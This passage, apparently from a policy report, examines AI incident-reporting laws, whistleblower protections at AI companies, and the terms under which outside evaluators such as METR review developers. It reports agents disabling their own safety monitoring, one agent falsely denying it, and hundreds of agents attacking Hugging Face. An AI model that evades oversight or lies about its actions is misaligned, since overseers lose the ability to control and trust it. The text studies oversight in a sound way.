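Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

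The case in which an agent weakened its developer's monitoring and then falsely denied it fits the state definition better than the Medicare breach does. However, the law covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, so a false statement made afterwards may not count unless it helped keep the monitoring weak. The episode must also have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI is the first to judge whether it did, and the company has tentatively called the behaviour benign, which suggests it would say no. If OpenAI did file a report with California, the public would have no right to see it.

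The voluntary list is more informative than a state summary is likely to be, because it describes individual events and names the company responsible, whereas the states' annual reports must be anonymous and aggregated. OpenAI also published most of the cases within about five months, sooner than an annual state report usually would.

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, when to publish them and how to describe them, and it can stop publishing them. A competitor that publishes nothing may look safer as a result. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even voluntary ones. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, however, and a list that leaves out an embarrassing case might not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

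### Changing the laws

In August 2026 OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported on 22 August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By then its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least ten days, and the company did not tell Services Australia for another 19 days. The people who wrote to California may not have known about the breach, but the dates suggest that a company can sincerely favour faster disclosure and still be slow to disclose.

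SB 53 gives California's officials little room to fix the definition of a critical safety incident themselves. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to that one. New York's office has more freedom because it may write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It could ask for more than the statute's narrow list without waiting for the legislature, though a developer might challenge a rule that went too far beyond the list.

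Congress could also act. As of 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, set them out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would bring information to the government in different ways:

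- Senator Adam Schiff, who pursued the withheld Ukraine complaint in 2019 as a House chairman, proposed the MONITOR Act. It would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so the government would have to hear about the model first.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn of a problem without waiting for the company to decide that it was reportable.
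- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create the regulator and the evaluations, but set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. SB 53 would cease to apply if Congress passed a law that preempted it. All three states may also designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with the state's. New York would still receive a copy of each incident report at the same time as the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so a developer that chose to follow the federal rules could lawfully stop sending its incident reports to the state.

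## Trade secrets, employment contracts and warnings to the public

When a company decides that a safety failure is not a reportable incident, an employee who disagrees could post the evidence online. She would risk being sued and losing her job, and possibly a good deal of money. US whistleblower laws would give her little protection, because they cover people who take a warning to certain officials or managers, not people who publish it.

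### What stops an employee from publishing

Under federal law, a trade secret is roughly any information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method would normally qualify. In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to reveal non-public information, which usually covers much more than trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and uses only public facts. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, but some contracts let the company cancel it if the employee breaks a promise.

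| Restraint | What it can stop | What breaking it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Revealing methods, code or model weights | A court order and damages, plus up to twice as much again for a wilful and malicious breach; in criminal cases, up to ten years in prison |
| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing almost anything non-public, including test results and emails | Dismissal, a court order, damages |
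| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company | Damages, or whatever penalty the contract sets |
| Equity terms | Whatever conduct the contract names | The employee's stake, which may be worth millions of dollars |

Someone who publishes a safety warning is unlikely to go to prison, because the main federal trade-secret offence requires an intent to benefit someone economically other than the owner. Contracts are the bigger obstacle. The tester who found that a biological-weapons filter fails one time in ten in Tagalog could argue that the failure rate isn't a trade secret, since a rival can't build anything with it. But her confidentiality agreement would almost certainly cover it.

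Companies also control what their staff may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI had felt a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covers the exit of Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who also complained of tightening limits on what he could publish. Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as a demand for complete freedom.

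### The OpenAI exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

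OpenAI relied on this threat and short deadlines. Gizmodo reported that some employees had just a week to sign or give up their equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake.

Altman replied that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the same statement, in which he said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published the April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that those papers gave the company sweeping power over employees' stakes. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the terms, since a chief executive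 signs many papers, but it makes his ignorance a poor excuse.

OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's equity, but that is little evidence of how well the threat worked. An employee who stays silent for fear of losing $2 million gives the company no reason to take the money.

On 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. The main exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

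OpenAI kept its confidentiality rules. A former employee could now call the company reckless but still could not publish the test results that would support the charge. Such general warnings can reach a large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October. But listeners can't check a warning whose evidence is confidential, and a company can answer it with equally general reassurance.

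### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
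2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise concerns openly with those bodies and with the public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

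The fourth commitment goes furthest because it covers confidential information. Employees should never release more of it than necessary, and once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, the signatories argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

The letter does not define when a process has "failed". Suppose the tester reports the faulty filter anonymously, and the directors read her report and approve the release anyway. She would probably say that the process had failed, while the company would say that it had worked and the directors had disagreed with her. A company that adopted the fourth commitment as written would invite that dispute, which may explain why none appears to have done so.

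Companies have done somewhat better on the other commitments. OpenAI had already met much of the first before the letter came out, by releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements and promising not to take away their equity. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause exists. That version is no longer in force.

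On the second commitment, Anthropic's anonymous channel under the same version usually led to an executive, not to the board. OpenAI and Meta have public channels for reporting concerns, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. No frontier developer seems to have set up the full route to the board, regulators and an independent body, or to have formally adopted the third commitment, which includes a right to address the public.

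The signatories had some reason to ask for anonymity. OpenAI had recently fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner has said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for a security memo he had shared with directors. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

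### What the law protects

Three laws now offer AI safety staff some protection, and a Senate bill would add more:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal, 2016) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation | A government agency, or people inside the company with power to act |
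| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act |

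None of the four covers disclosure to the press or the public.

US law can protect federal employees who speak to reporters, as long as no statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 2015 to Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the Transportation Security Administration had fired for telling a reporter about cancelled missions. The AI Whistleblower Initiative explains that the EU's whistleblowing directive protects people who go public after other channels fail, and thinks California should have offered the same protection.

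#### The federal trade secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act prevents a company from using trade secret law against someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity might therefore not cover a tester whose company released a dangerous model lawfully, and it does not mention claims for breach of contract. Employers must describe the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer staff to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee, but cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful breaches.

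#### SB 53's rules for employees

SB 53 fills part of this gap by letting an employee report a danger even if no law has been broken. A frontier developer may not retaliate for such a report or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents one, according to the text at Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*.

The danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues contrast this with the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. The tester might well meet that standard, since her filter is supposed to block help with biological weapons.

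Her job also counts in her favour, because the law gives this protection only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A sales engineer who saw the same test results would have no protection for reporting the danger, though any employee may report a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary of "covered employee" unclear, and employees who wrongly think they are covered may learn otherwise only after being fired.

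The list of protected recipients on FindLaw includes the attorney general but not the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a legal violation to any government agency, but an employee who warns the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee every month and share disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any whom the employee accuses. This is the closest thing safety staff have to a legal right to reach the board. It is too slow for the tester who found the fault ten days before release,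 because the directors might not hear about it for three months.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, but she has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision, which can be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell which account is true.

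#### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would lower the threshold for reporting dangers and apply nationwide. A worker who proved retaliation would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

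Senator Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Legisletter's page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further action as of early June 2026. Later that month Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on the defense bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026), so none of these protections was yet law.

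### Protection for a person and authority for an office

A whistleblower law limits what an employer can do to someone who has already spoken, but it does not require anyone to speak or give any office the power to publish. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows why this difference matters.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation that it said found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He responded that talking to METR was his job.

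The other two cases come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors, who side with the researchers. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Without knowing what information OpenAI meant, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

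If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 would probably not protect what he told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor a superior at OpenAI. Even if a court gave him his job back under a better law, the ruling would not make any findings public, and he or anyone who replaced him would still need OpenAI's permission to send METR another document.

A statute requires IGs to post audits, and the duty passes to the next IG. The IGs dismissed in 2025 had the opposite problem to Korbak's, because they lost their jobs while their offices kept the power to publish. To inform the public reliably, a safety team would need both the authority to publish and protection for the people who use it.

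### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A training method may have been expensive to develop, and a rival who reads about it can copy it at little expense. Details of a weak filter or an unguarded server could help an attacker before anyone fixes the fault. Staff also need to write frankly to one another, and an engineer who expects a memo to reach the press may leave out the most worrying part. OpenAI made a similar argument when it defended the dismissals, saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

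Redaction can deal with much of the first two concerns. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, separates trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his terms, a trade secret would help another organisation to replicate a system, while confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The tester could write that "a filter on a high-risk subject fails about one time in ten in at least one language". Customers would learn something important, competitors would learn almost nothing, and an attacker would still have to find the subject and the language. (That search might not take long, so she should probably wait for a repair if one is coming soon.)

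Some findings make no sense without the secret part, so they are better suited to a confidential report to an official than to a public warning. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. They argued that it would reduce the risk of trade secrets leaking to competitors and make officials more likely to act on reports. Its success would depend on its staff. In preliminary results from a survey of AI company insiders, the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that very few trusted the government to handle reports quickly and knowledgeably. But people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried about this.

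Neither remedy does much to encourage candour, because colleagues may hold back if they think any outsider will read their words. But secrecy can also keep staff from speaking up. The three dismissed researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Redaction also requires someone to decide what is sensitive. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. Unless an employee and the company have agreed in advance who decides, an employee who redacts a document alone risks the company disagreeing afterwards.

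## Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Before starting work, an outside evaluator can agree with the company on what counts as sensitive, in a contract that covers what the evaluator may see and publish. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, has worked under several such agreements and disclosed many of their terms. Developers could remove or block much of what METR wrote, though METR says they used this power sparingly.

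### What developers could block

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 carried a "note on independence" because OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. In an online comment answering for METR, Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

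METR (2026) gave a fuller account of OpenAI's legal position when it evaluated another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

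An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding is most damaging. If private data had convinced METR that the model was too dangerous to release, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. METR could still have published conclusions based only on public information, but that information might not have been enough to support a warning.

Anthropic's terms gave it even more formal power in spring 2026, when METR reviewed the risk reports in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information and also veto the whole review. It did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

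Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could have asked why the review never appeared. The intelligence IG's 2019 notice to Congress worked similarly, disclosing that a complaint existed but not what it alleged.

The review that Anthropic allowed METR to publish was critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the survey could not distinguish no chance from nearly even odds. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model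 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field. It published two versions of its review on 8 May, 63 days after the review officially began and 11 days after sending Anthropic the final versions. One version assessed the report as Anthropic had written it, and the other allowed for expected corrections.

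Outside reviewers can also check a company's redactions, which no state law requires anyone to do. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, the evaluators applied four tests to five redacted passages:

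- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Was there a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any redaction matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR thought all five redactions were defensible, though it would have relabelled one and thought Anthropic could safely release part of another. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic explained itself in private correspondence. Readers could see that METR had changed its mind, but they couldn't always see the evidence that persuaded it.

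The terms have not steadily loosened. Charnock and colleagues note that four developers let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without first getting their approval. That was in May 2026, but a month later OpenAI's approval was again necessary for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

| METR's work | Published | Developer's power over the text | Changes METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation | August 2025 | Review before publication | Three kinds of redaction, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
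| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) | May 2026 | No right of approval | Some context removed, without a mark at each omission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | June 2026 | Approval, and a right to block conclusions based on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
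| Hugging Face investigation | August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information, except an outline of scope and terms | Some redactions, and edits to tone after feedback |

METR's *Updates* page lists two later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November, but does not give their terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI asked them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

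The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. The usual explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had been that the agents wanted to steal test solutions.

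OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July.) The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

The seven questions the investigators had to answer covered the models, their instructions, the test and the agents' behaviour, but not what OpenAI's managers knew. On 27 June, within the chosen dates, OpenAI's responders had advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. An IG would normally want to know who received that advice and whether anyone told the board, and the agency could not ordinarily exclude those questions.

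The data were also limited. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, selected by its own search, and later a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, but they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

Many of the records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents made mistakes, some of which took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that these agents had been deceptive. A larger team with more time could have checked more of the records by hand, though probably not all of them.

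#### Redactions and edits

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

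METR states on the first page that, except where otherwise noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is more reassuring than a company's own explanation of its redactions, because it comes from people who read the original. But METR's conclusions covered only seven questions, so a redacted passage could be irrelevant to all of them and still matter to the public.

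OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

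### Proposed terms for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its own AI agents. Anthropic fixed one of the bugs found in the assessment in less than 24 hours. METR's public account describes no procedure for a case in which Anthropic declined to fix it.

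In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed terms to settle such matters in advance. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of staff doing similar work, with a way to ask for more if they found something unexpected. The developer could require company laptops and restrict copies taken off the premises. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and would not accept payment that depended on their findings. In return, the developer would promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

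#### Four levels of public disclosure

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Least risk of exposing secrets | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Some openness at little risk | People may mistake having a review for passing one |
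| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Less material to check for sensitive details | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| Detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | Readers can test the conclusions | More work, and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, which matches the default schedule for confidential summaries of internal risks under California's SB 53. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. It could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

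The developer would then publish its response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining any others. It would also report on its progress, much as an IG's semiannual report lists the recommendations that the agency has not yet carried out.

The paper also discusses an "exit clause", which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most tempted to use the clause after a bad review, and the paper recommends guaranteeing that developers can't block findings.

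#### Four levels of escalation

| Level | Who receives an unresolved concern | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal procedure | Whoever the evaluators already deal with | Easy for a developer to accept | Evaluators have nowhere to go if the developer ignores them |
| Senior safety employee | A named person accountable for the response | Clear responsibility | That person may play the problem down or lack the power to fix it |
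| Independent oversight body | The board, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Authority over management | The body may lack independence or real power |
| Government body | An agency chosen in advance | Possible powers to investigate and order repairs | Developers may refuse to take part |

Charnock and colleagues propose using these in sequence. A named senior employee would receive every finding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go on to the board or another oversight body. As a last resort, in exceptional cases such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, the government would receive a largely unredacted report written for the purpose. They concede that this last step may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, and treat it as a later addition.

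They do not examine which concerns are serious enough to escalate. Congress similarly left "particularly serious or flagrant" undefined in the rule on seven-day letters. A contract with an outside evaluator could give examples, such as a failed safeguard against biological weapons.

Suppose that ten days before a model's release, and one day after the latest quarterly report, an embedded evaluator finds that the filter against requests for help with biological weapons fails one time in ten in Tagalog. She tells the senior safety employee, and when the release stays on schedule she goes to the board's safety committee. If the directors approve the release, the public may not hear about the fault until the next quarterly report, about 80 days after the model comes out. The company could remove the word "Tagalog" from that report but not the failure rate. An urgent interim report would be faster,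 and a quarterly minimum doesn't forbid one, but the contract would need to allow it.

### The broader audit scheme

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits that cover more of the company. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy adviser. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

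The scheme grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At AI Assurance Level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine more of the organisation. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Readers of METR's Hugging Face investigation had to work out its reliability from many pages of limitations, and a grade like this would have helped them.

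Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary or redacted report while sharing the full one with executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators. Directors would routinely receive the full report, whereas under the embedded-assessment proposal, evaluators must first decide that a concern is serious or unresolved. Routine delivery is safer because evaluators who want to stay on good terms with management don't have to make that awkward decision.

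They also want standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held. Three of the authors work at METR, so they might carry out some of the additional audits they recommend, though they would also have to meet the stricter standards.

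### Promises since the investigation

Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to doing so. He described an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact findings simply for being unfavourable. Sam Altman later committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without going as far.

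Amodei's terms would clearly improve on the veto that Anthropic held in the spring. But "commercially sensitive" could be read to cover almost any bad news about a model, since such news could drive customers away from its developer. Evaluators would need the final say on what the phrase covers, or at least the right to tell readers when they disagreed.

As the paper describes them, neither promise amounts to a signed contract, which would settle who can end the access and what happens when the two sides disagree about a redaction. Brundage and colleagues observed in January that developers usually grant deep access under individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. METR has been more open, summarising its terms in its reports, but outsiders can't check the wording from a summary.

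Both companies have since worked with METR again. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The tests led to this fix, but they were temporary, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence. In October, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

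### Access by invitation

A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. It can also commission reviews only when it expects good results. OpenAI's July 2026 invitation is a partial counterexample because it followed an embarrassing incident. But the incident was already public, and the company still chose which parts of it the investigators could study.

Public promises make it harder for a company to shut evaluators out, because people will notice, but law would be more dependable. Charnock and colleagues point out that US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a continuous presence at the largest banks. For AI, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside developers. Until laws like these are in force, evaluators who lose access can still test public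 models and publish whatever they find, as METR has done with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, though they would learn little about how a company uses its models internally.

Dependence on invitations also gives evaluators a reason to be gentle with developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though it does accept access and computing credits from developers. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation. It also raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly depends on developers for money, but it does need them for access, which donors can't supply.

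METR's publications are some evidence that its findings were not seriously softened. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic held a veto. When OpenAI had to approve the text, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same setup. After METR complained about missing data in August, it was invited back and given more data. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict of very low risk, so these cases don't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

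Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. These measures would reduce evaluators' personal loyalty to the developer but would do less about their employer's interest in being invited back, which is a good reason to let several organisations do the work or to make access compulsory.

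### The risk of leaks

Evaluators with employee-like access may see training methods and unfixed weaknesses that companies have good reason to keep private, and may come across secrets unrelated to their work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some of its precautions. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames.

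The worry is still reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the most valuable material can stay on company machines. Courts may also find it easier to demand documents that have been shared with evaluators, so the contract should specify how both sides would handle such an order.

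Redaction and short delays can protect sensitive details, so the need to protect them doesn't justify giving a company a veto over an evaluator's conclusions. A company that wants to suppress the sentence "the monitoring did not work" is probably protecting its reputation.

### Why evaluators still need the staff

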